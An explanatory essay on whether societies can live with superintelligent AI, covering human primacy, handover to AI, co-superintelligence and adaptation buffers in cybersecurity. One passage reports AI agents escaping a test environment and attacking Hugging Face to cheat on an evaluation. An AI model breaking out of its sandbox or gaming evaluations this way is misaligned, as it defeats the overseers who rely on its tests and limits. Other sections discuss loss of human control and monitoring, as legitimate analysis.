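# Living with superintelligent AI: whether societies can adapt and keep people at the centre of work

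## Where the idea of living with superintelligent AI comes from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the most capable people. Many people who build AI, and some who study it, think human life can continue alongside such systems and even improve, as long as societies adapt and people keep deciding what the systems are for. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has published versions of this view since 2023. Others think this is wishful thinking. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly AI improves and how quickly companies adopt it, and partly about how much people can hand over to machines while still running their own affairs.

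### The terms

OpenAI has changed what it means by superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) the company used the word for systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence, or AGI, its term for AI that is generally smarter than people. The definition it published in April 2026, quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, is AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". The last few words make the definition much harder to meet. Chess, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz brings up in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, shows the difference. For a while after computers overtook the best human players, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the person stopped adding anything. Under OpenAI's definition, chess programs became superintelligent at chess only at that later point,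 rather than when they first overtook the best players. Press reports tend to drop the distinction. Goldman (2026), covering the same document for *Fortune*, wrote only of AI that outperforms the smartest humans.

A capability is something an AI system can do in tests or in the laboratory, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to users, firms and institutions. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between what AI could do and what most people did with it immense. An employer that adopts a capability may use it for automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, or for augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the task better. Software that drafts contracts can let a law firm employ fewer lawyers, or let the same lawyers take on more clients.

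An AI agent is a system that works on a task through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each one. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot take it back afterwards, which is why OpenAI's proposals of April 2026, as The Decoder reports, include plans for containing dangerous models already in circulation.

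Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. It could determine how quickly societies have to adapt. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that researchers were already using AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, distinct from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

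### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September. Programming has changed as much. In *Import AI 477*, the text of a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) said that AI systems were better at programming than the vast majority of software engineers, and that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did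 in the company's first four years. This skill also brings risks, since a system that writes good code can find the security holes in other people's. Dean Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, described a rush that autumn to disclose serious flaws that AI had found in core internet infrastructure. In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to develop drugs that are now in trials.

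It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond mathematics and code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Altman wrote in mid-2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. Use inside companies is more uneven. The Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, from July 2026, describes firms learning how long it takes to use the tools effectively, and cites a survey in which around a fifth of American business leaders said the internal reports they received on AI were more positive than the facts warranted.

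### From gaining time to keeping control

In its early form, the goal was about the speed of change. In a 2023 statement on how it planned to develop AGI, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one. The company would release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each. People would experience the benefits and harms while the stakes were still fairly low, governments would have time to write rules, and society and AI could "co-evolve". But OpenAI expected the last stages to go quickly even if the early ones were slow, and it thought developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, even if no technical safety problem required it.

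Altman's 2025 essay, two years later, left out this qualification. Its title came from "the singularity", an idea that Clark traces to the writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge described a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that existing ways of understanding the world no longer work. Altman used the word for a less dramatic change. He expected it to come gradually, with each marvel soon seeming routine. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he thought people could adapt to almost anything and would find new things to do. He proposed that developers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country hold too much of it. He did not discuss slowing down. OpenAI returned to the idea more tentatively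 that November, when it wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow as it approached recursive self-improvement.

The companies' message about jobs was much gloomier at this time. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs. OpenAI was still preparing for heavy job losses in April 2026, when it published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, subtitled "Ideas to keep people first". According to The Decoder, the ideas included a public fund that would pay every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, and extra support for the unemployed that would start automatically once indicators of disruption crossed a set level. Employees would also get a formal say in how their workplace used AI. Goldman reported that critics saw the package as a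 cover for avoiding regulation.

Within weeks, both men had softened their warnings. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, having expected AI to eliminate more of them by then. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the industry had underestimated how far it could "keep people at the center of everything". Amodei now stressed that if AI does 90% of a job, the worker can spend the whole day on the remaining 10% and get ten times as much done. This assumes demand for ten times as much of the product. He still wrote in a June essay that "enduring job loss" remained possible, the Hindustan Times notes. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to bring significant cuts in headcount also fell, from around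 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026.

What the executives say about jobs is poor evidence of what will happen to jobs, because they may have had several reasons for changing their message. David Autor, an MIT economist, offered the newspaper two explanations, both of which could be true. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not collapsing as they had expected, or they may have realised that it is bad business to advertise a product as the ruin of the economy. The Yale Budget Lab had so far found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. But The Decoder also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, adds that American voters had turned sharply against AI and that OpenAI had an interest in looking friendlier to workers than Anthropic. Smith also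 shows that Altman's own reversal was smaller than it looked. Altman had worried about a "new idle class" in 2014 and predicted in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, but by 2024 he was writing that people would not run out of things to do.

In the second half of 2026 the promise widened to cover human control as well as work. In July agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. That month Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes a sceptic, Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, who replied that the agents had been pursuing a task people gave them, had set no goals of their own, and had not prevented OpenAI from shutting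 them down. In August OpenAI began publishing *Intelligence Age*, a series of essays on the future society and economy. Ball, who heads the team behind it, wrote in the launch essay, *These Parchment Barriers*, that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that would seem alien today.

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that humanity should determine its own future, but at that time it presented a gradual transition as the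 main way to get there. By the end of 2026, it no longer treated gradualness as enough.

### What has to be true

For people to live well with superintelligent AI, societies must be able to adjust in time, people must still have worthwhile things to do, and it must be possible to deploy AI so that people make the decisions. Someone can believe that any one of these conditions will be met and doubt the others.

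Altman is confident that societies can adjust in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also confident in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, but about a different future from the one Altman describes. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take up new technology slowly, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea. OpenAI has presented their view alongside a rival one, in which superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed and ordinary regulation cannot do much about it. Zvi doubts that societies can adjust, and argues that people do not adapt to a competitor that is sufficiently more capable than they are.

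Technology executives are the most prominent optimists about what people will do all day. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has consistently predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has even predicted a shortage of labour. Prominent economists disagree about the long run. Worthwhile things to do need not be paid jobs, and Altman has conceded that future occupations may not look like real jobs to anyone alive now. He thinks they will exist because people care about other people and not much about machines. Zvi partly agrees, since he thinks AI cannot replace people in activities that only count if a human does them. He thinks AI will do everything else better, including any new jobs that appear, so much of the disagreement is about how many such activities there are.

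Narayanan and Kapoor are again the calmest about whether people can go on making the decisions. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, without drastic policy, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. OpenAI now treats human control as something developers and governments must deliberately secure. Ball also wants people to stay in control, but explains why they might not. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and machines may remove that need, so people could go on voting and still lose their power. Zvi has a more basic doubt about plans that leave the hard choices to "society". He asks what that word would refer to once the most capable agents in it are AIs.

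## What coexistence could mean, and who would be in charge

Coexistence is a lasting state in which people live alongside superintelligent AI. Those who hope for it disagree about who would be in charge. Some want people to keep the final say however capable AI becomes. Some expect people who use AI to stay ahead of AI working alone. Others think people should also adjust to the needs of AI, or would let an AI they believed to be benevolent direct society. Other people would rather nobody built superintelligence at all.

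### Human primacy

Human primacy means that people, not AI systems, have the final say over economies, governments and the direction of society. AI could still do any amount of the work, as long as people can change that direction.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made the case for human primacy in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026 and then in his essay on the "silent consensus", his name for a widespread belief in the AI industry that people will lose the final say. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that those who hold this belief think the outcome is inevitable, but not necessarily good. Ball expects competition between companies to cause much of this loss of control. He objects to the outcome even though he allows that people might live very well afterwards if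 the machines valued them highly and shared the wealth.

So Ball values human primacy for its own sake, and not only as a safety measure that could be given up once AI had proved trustworthy. In his August essay he wrote that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the loss of people's long-run autonomy. At Harvard he added that because people built civilisation, the conversation about its future should remain a human one, even if AI systems join it. He called this attitude "human chauvinism", according to The Harvard Salient, a student magazine.

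Ball is less sure that primacy will survive. He told his audience that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the outcome is inevitable, but it is weak evidence about systems that outperform people assisted by AI, because few such systems exist yet. Ball also conceded that if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". According to the Salient, he was prepared to consider confining knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry.

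Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, would build the limits into the technology. In November 2025 he proposed "humanist superintelligence": very advanced AI that always serves people, concentrates on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and has limited autonomy. He would prefer not to build a general-purpose system with a great deal of autonomy, while Ball's definition of primacy could allow one as long as human institutions could overrule it.

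The Salient agrees with Ball that people should stay in charge but thinks he has failed to say why. It reads his vision of "a man expanded" by AI as only a vision of people who know more, and argues that making Sam Altman infinitely knowledgeable would not make him care more about human autonomy. The magazine says Ball leaves out virtue, the ability to choose well as well as freely. It suspects a commercial motive, since a company that sells AI to everyone cannot easily tell its customers that some uses are better for them than others.

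This is partly unfair, because a theory of who should decide need not cover what they should decide. Democracies manage without agreement on the good life, and someone would have to define virtue before an AI could be designed to make people virtuous. But if an AI would govern better than people do, anyone who still wants people to govern needs a reason, and "because we are human" is a weak one. Ball offers a better reason, autonomy, but says little about why it should outweigh everything else.

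### Co-superintelligence

Narayanan, who sees AI as a "normal technology", thinks people may be able to stay in charge without being outclassed. In his July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. Co-superintelligence is the state in which the people who use AI win. He argues that learning and tools limit what people can do much more than biology does. A visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. In his view, AI is another tool, so each improvement in AI also makes the people who use it more capable.

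Narayanan's goal is for the best person using the best AI to outperform that AI working alone. In April 2026, OpenAI defined superintelligence as AI that, working alone, outperforms the best person using it. Under that definition, superintelligence makes Narayanan's goal impossible, because both conditions can't hold for the same task.

OpenAI's condition is also odd, because AI can outperform a person working with AI only if the person slows it down or makes its answer worse, as happened in chess. The person can always copy out the AI's answer, and the pair then does exactly as well as the AI alone, apart from the delay.

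Narayanan could answer that superintelligence in OpenAI's sense may arrive for some tasks and never for most. He thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos makes a precise forecast a year ahead practically impossible for anyone. Where people using AI have already reached the limit, AI alone can match them but not outperform them. His case depends heavily on how many tasks are like this, which he does not say.

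He also expects people's work to shift from producing things to deciding what to produce and judging the results. An AI cannot easily beat people at deciding what they want, since their wants set the standard. But it might predict what they would want on reflection better than they could themselves, and at least one proposal for handover relies on this.

Narayanan's remaining answer is to use policy to prevent a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people. He calls such a world "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. But if governments have to stop AI from acting alone, people are in charge because they have insisted on it rather than because they perform better. This is Ball's position. Narayanan grants that staying ahead of AI might become impossible in some distant future, after which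 only that insistence would keep people in charge.

That future may be closer than it looked in July, when Narayanan told the conference that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of human science. Four months later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't refute Narayanan's wider argument, since he expected AI to do best at checkable tasks like mathematics, but it does make "nowhere close" hard to defend. If Alpöge's own ideas mattered to the proof, it is a good example of co-superintelligence; if they did not, mathematics is becoming like chess, where AI no longer needs human help.

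The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to scoring people and machines on one scale. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) argues that talk of "superhuman" AI implicitly erases what is most important about being human. The definitions above are open to this objection because they rank people and machines by performance alone. A crane lifts more than any person, but nobody calls it superhuman or expects it to decide where a building should go. Even being better at every task would not by itself entitle an AI to run anything. The objection is less help to a person whose employer cares only about the tasks.

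### Adjusting to what AI needs

In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2026) argues that AI should fit human needs and that humanity should also align itself with the needs of AI. He thinks the exploitation of increasingly capable machines has disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism, which matter even if machines can never truly think as people do. He wants alignment to help machines understand what they are, or "perhaps who" they are, instead of enslaving them. He suggests that this form of alignment could give people a bright future in a world they share with more capable minds.

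Coexistence leaves open who would be in charge. People accept duties to animals and small children without giving them a vote, and a parliament could grant AI systems protections in the same way while keeping human primacy. But people would give up part of the final say if AI systems had seats in the parliament or rights that no human majority could remove. The case for any of these arrangements also depends on whether AI systems have morally relevant needs. Degroot calls cognition something of a mystery even in humans, and he is right that nobody can rule out such needs in AI. His historical comparison is weaker support, because colonialism was wrong for what it did to beings who could certainly suffer.

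### Handover

Handover means deliberately entrusting the direction of society to an AI system believed to be benevolent. The blogger Scott Alexander defends it in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of the people on it, because handover is meant to be good for people. He sees the state as a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution. He argues that people would let robots collect rubbish if the robots did it more safely and cleanly than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that people who would make an exception for legislators are nationalists of a sort, who want a leader of their own kind so that they can feel good about being on top.

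Alexander offers five versions, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", applies only to force and is named after the doctrine under which Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the republic. Like Ball, he starts from the worry that AI will free rulers from needing people's cooperation. If machine soldiers obey the president, the president can stage a coup, and if several officials must agree on their orders, those officials can stage one together. Alexander's solution is to build soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to take part in a coup. He admits that this is already a form of handover, since the government would ultimately depend on the values of its machines.

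Defenders of human primacy face a dilemma over whether machines should always obey people. If they do, they will obey the few people who give the orders, and most of humanity could lose its say without any AI disobeying, but letting machines refuse some orders gives them a say in what happens. Alexander mentions a possible solution, requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order with private digital keys, though he thinks it is unlikely to happen. Ball wants new institutions to prevent such a concentration of power, but he would still have to specify when the machines should refuse.

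The stronger versions go beyond the army. In "President Claude", an AI that cannot lie and wants only to serve runs for election against human politicians. In "Parliament of Angels", each citizen has an AI representative that has learned the citizen's political views. It votes as the citizen would with better information and thousands of hours to negotiate, and the citizen can overrule it. The strongest version is called "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

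Alexander says most of this is a thought experiment. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is closer to a plan. Its six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and researchers use the time to learn how to train honest, altruistic systems and verify the results. According to a Japanese summary, ITmedia's *A US–China agreement is needed to avoid ruin from AI*, control of infrastructure and the armed forces can then pass to AI, but only if it has proved safe.

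Ruxandra Teslo, a science writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, was alarmed by how many people there regarded handover as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her he would prefer something else but saw no other option. Teslo thinks these people are sincere, though she accepts that those who build a technology are often bad at predicting its effects. Her evidence comes from conversations, so it cannot show how common the view is.

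She doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. She asks at what point most of humanity would get to consent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and how people would remain useful to one another. They would be comfortable, but they would no longer decide their civilisation's direction. The question about consent is the hardest for Alexander to answer, because it arises even if the AI is everything he hopes. President Claude would have to win an election, and voters could presumably remove it at the next one, but nobody could vote out "God", and people born later would never have had a choice.

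### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies joined the argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on the 25th that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, as well as an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Rivals had been attacking the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

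Mills linked the view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by citing Amodei's public remarks. In February Amodei had told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems directing scientific research and giving people orders, and in an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

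Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Zvi reproduces most of the reply in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei wrote that advocates of autocracy have said for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and he thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view was mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei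 says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Suleyman agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

The denial is credible, within limits. Zvi found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence was the 2023 slide, which Zvi doubts the company had fully approved. Most of the remarks in Axios were about tasks. The one about distributing resources is harder to explain away, since that is a large part of what governments do, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. He was also speaking for himself. His employees may believe what the sources said they believe, although Zvi mentions one prominent exception, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who disavowed the silent consensus. Everyone involved had a commercial interest.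 Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its competitors gain if customers and voters think it wants machines in charge.

### Not building it

People who oppose building superintelligence are, strictly speaking, rejecting coexistence with it, though they may be happy to live with less capable AI. Some would never build it, while others would wait until researchers can show that it is safe. They also disagree about whether one company should stop if the others continue. Someone can support a pause without belonging to this group. *AI 2040* recommends a long delay followed by a handover, and Zvi explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a worldwide pause by agreement but opposes calls for companies to stop unilaterally.

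Zvi refuses because he can find no stable alternative to handover. He thinks companies that promise human control have no plan for keeping it once their systems are much more capable than they are. His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Zvi thinks well of the proposal but points out that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. If Zvi is right, anyone who puts primacy above everything else must be willing not to build. OpenAI accepted this in its statement of 30 November.

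### A parliament with a better adviser

Suppose an AI advises a national parliament. Everyone knows it means well, and its advice is better than anything a parliament could devise. The parliament can overrule it by an ordinary vote but never does. Do people still have the final say?

A parliament that follows an AI's advice every time is still in charge in law. British monarchs can likewise refuse to approve an act of parliament, but none has since 1708, and nobody thinks the monarch governs Britain. A company's board may also never dismiss its chief executive, yet it remains in control because it could replace him within days. A monarch who vetoed a bill would cause a constitutional crisis. Whether the parliament is more like the board or the monarch depends on whether its members could recognise advice they ought to reject, and whether the country could cope if they rejected it. If both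 are true, the members can follow the AI every time and still be in charge, just as a patient who always takes a good doctor's advice still decides about her own treatment. If they no longer understand the advice, or nobody else could run what the AI runs, their power is only ceremonial.

Ball would have to defend the parliament's right to choose the worse option simply because it prefers that option. Amodei has said much the same, but the case is hard to fit with his distinction between governing and doing tasks. Drafting a budget is a task and passing it is governing, but when a parliament passes every draft unchanged, whoever writes the drafts is governing. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry is finding it harder to separate governing from doing tasks.

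Narayanan would not want the parliament to behave like this. He warns against using AI as a black box, and against a "dependence spiral" in which people lose their skill at the tasks they delegate. Members should question the advice and improve on it. But once their changes make the laws worse, co-superintelligence gives them no reason to continue. Degroot's idea raises a different difficulty, because an adviser with needs of its own has a conflict of interest whenever the parliament votes on how to treat AI.

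The arrangement is close to Alexander's own proposal, the Parliament of Angels, in which citizens can also overrule their representatives. The mildest forms of handover are thus nearly the same as the most deferential forms of primacy. They differ in whether people can take the power back, and that ability can change gradually, without anyone voting on it.

People who oppose building superintelligence can reject the example because it assumes that everyone knows the AI means well. Nobody has yet explained how a parliament could verify this about a system more capable than all its members. The example also assumes that the parliament would keep its veto even if rival countries let their AI advisers act without waiting for a vote.

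## How a society adapts to a new AI capability

Whoever ends up in charge, societies will have to adjust to each new AI capability before it does too much damage. They have done this with other dangerous technologies, such as cars. In Britain, road collisions involving pedestrians rose for years and then fell, partly because people became more careful and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use this history in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* to argue that adaptation usually takes deliberate planning, and they set out what that planning would involve for AI.

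### The chain from capability to harm

The path from an AI capability to harm can be divided into five steps. The first is development, when someone creates the capability. The second is diffusion, when it becomes available to various users. The third is use, when someone does something with it that could cause harm. If this use leads to a harmful event, that event is the initial harm, and the damage that follows is the impact.

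Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a personally tailored message to get into the employer's computers. A company builds a model that writes convincing messages, and criminals get hold of it and use it for spear phishing. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for a message and the criminals reach confidential files. The impact can be far worse than the break-in. If the employer makes weapons, the criminals might sell the designs to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it.

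A society can intervene at any point along this chain. Bernardi and colleagues call an intervention "capability-modifying" if it affects a capability's development or diffusion. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse harmful requests, or release it to a few customers first. Societal adaptation works on the later steps, reducing the harm that capabilities do without changing which ones exist or who has them. There is the same distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a hotter world.

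Bernardi and colleagues want both kinds of intervention, but they expect those that modify capabilities to become less effective. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can afford to train a dangerous model, and some of them will release it without safeguards. Restrictions also block legitimate uses, because a model without knowledge of virology can help neither a bioterrorist nor a medical student.

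These are good reasons to adapt, but adaptation shifts the burden from the few rich companies that a restriction on AI models would affect to every school and hospital that might become a target.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Avoidance reduces harmful use. A company can make it harder for criminals to find the names and contact details of its staff, and a government can threaten the criminals with punishment. Defence makes the messages that still arrive less likely to work, for example by training staff to recognise them or by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the weapons maker keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot tell which designs are real.

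Each of these measures lowers one term in a simple formula:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 phishing messages a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The company can expect 20 successful attacks and a loss of $1 million. Suppose avoidance then halves the number of attempts, defence cuts the chance of success to 0.5%, and remedy halves the loss from each success. The expected loss falls to 500 × 0.5% × $25,000, or $62,500. The reductions multiply, so together the three measures cut the loss sixteenfold, although none alone would cut it more than fourfold.

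Then AI makes messages so easy to write that attempts rise from 500 to 10,000. The expected loss is now $1.25 million, more than before the company took any precautions. The precautions are as effective as ever, and without them the expected loss would be $20 million. A rise in total harm therefore does not prove that adaptation has failed, because AI may have spread faster than defences improved. The numbers are invented and the formula leaves out some factors. AI could also make each message more convincing, which would raise the chance of success.

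Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a harm that needs no criminal, in which decisions pass from people to AI. The use here is a growing reliance on AI. Company boards, governments and armies let AI make more decisions because it seems to decide more efficiently than people do. As its work becomes harder for people to check, they start to rely on AI auditors as well. The initial harm occurs when AI alone is making high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them. The impact could be a series of bad decisions, people who can no longer manage without AI, or, in the worst case, a permanent loss of control over society.

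To avoid harm, regulators could keep AI out of certain roles until it had been shown to be trustworthy, as they keep new drugs off the market until trials are done. Defence could mean requiring a person to approve some decisions, auditing other decisions before anyone acts on them, and protecting whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI from its position, much as antitrust authorities can undo company decisions that hurt consumers.

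Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim they would work. The remedy looks the weakest, because in this case the initial harm destroys the means of repairing it. Like the parliament with an AI adviser, the agency has real power only while people can still judge the AI's work and replace it.

Because new capabilities keep arriving, societies have to adapt repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, compares possible responses, carries some out, and measures the results. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. A society can be good at one part of the cycle and bad at another. For example, societies took decades to act on smoking after the danger was widely understood.

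### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, discusses how much time a society has to adapt. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so at first only a few companies have its capabilities. But the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, so many others soon have them too. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will be able to do and can prepare for it.

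Toner thinks this makes it unrealistic to keep a dangerous capability from criminals permanently. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin with the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Rules about the most advanced AI systems are easier to enforce because training them takes enormous computing clusters, but a terrorist could use a less advanced system that is good enough for the purpose.

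She would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay wide access to a capability, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that work on defences starts sooner. Many of the defences have little to do with AI. For example, governments could stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

For this to work, the buffer must last longer than it takes to put defences in place, and that time varies enormously between defenders. In an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner contrasts a disaffected teenager, who can use a new model almost at once, with the thousands of American infrastructure operators who must work through very old code. Even if AI ultimately helps defenders more than attackers, she expects a dangerous period before the defenders catch up.

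Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to transform the economy only slowly, also argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption by firms may give workers time to adjust, but it therefore also makes defence harder. They are still fairly hopeful, because software that can find security flaws far faster than any person became mainly a tool for defenders, even though it has been free to download for years. They admit that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

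### The test in 2026

Cybersecurity is the first field where anyone can check Toner's condition against events. The simplest measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers can still restrict access. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

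Other estimates are similar. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models lagged closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested models on separate security tasks and on simulated company networks, and open models were further behind on the networks. On separate tasks, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found that an earlier Z.ai model matched the cyber skills of a closed model released four months before it. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported that Epoch AI had put the lag in general ability at about a year in late 2024. The buffer is certainly short, but it is hard to say whether it is still shrinking, since Epoch AI and the institute use different tests.

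Not everyone can run an open-weight model on the day it comes out. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the recommended set-up for one of the largest has 64 or more specialised chips, and that models small enough for a single chip are much weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports that the best performance takes up to a year to reach consumer hardware. These limits offer some protection against lone amateurs, but a criminal group can rent the chips.

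Anthropic tried to use the buffer. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws and build working attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 was released in August. Fasano and colleagues, who published their analysis through Anthropic, say it has strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model in this field. By Anthropic's comparison, defenders had about four months, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Z.ai added a little time by holding back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3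 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

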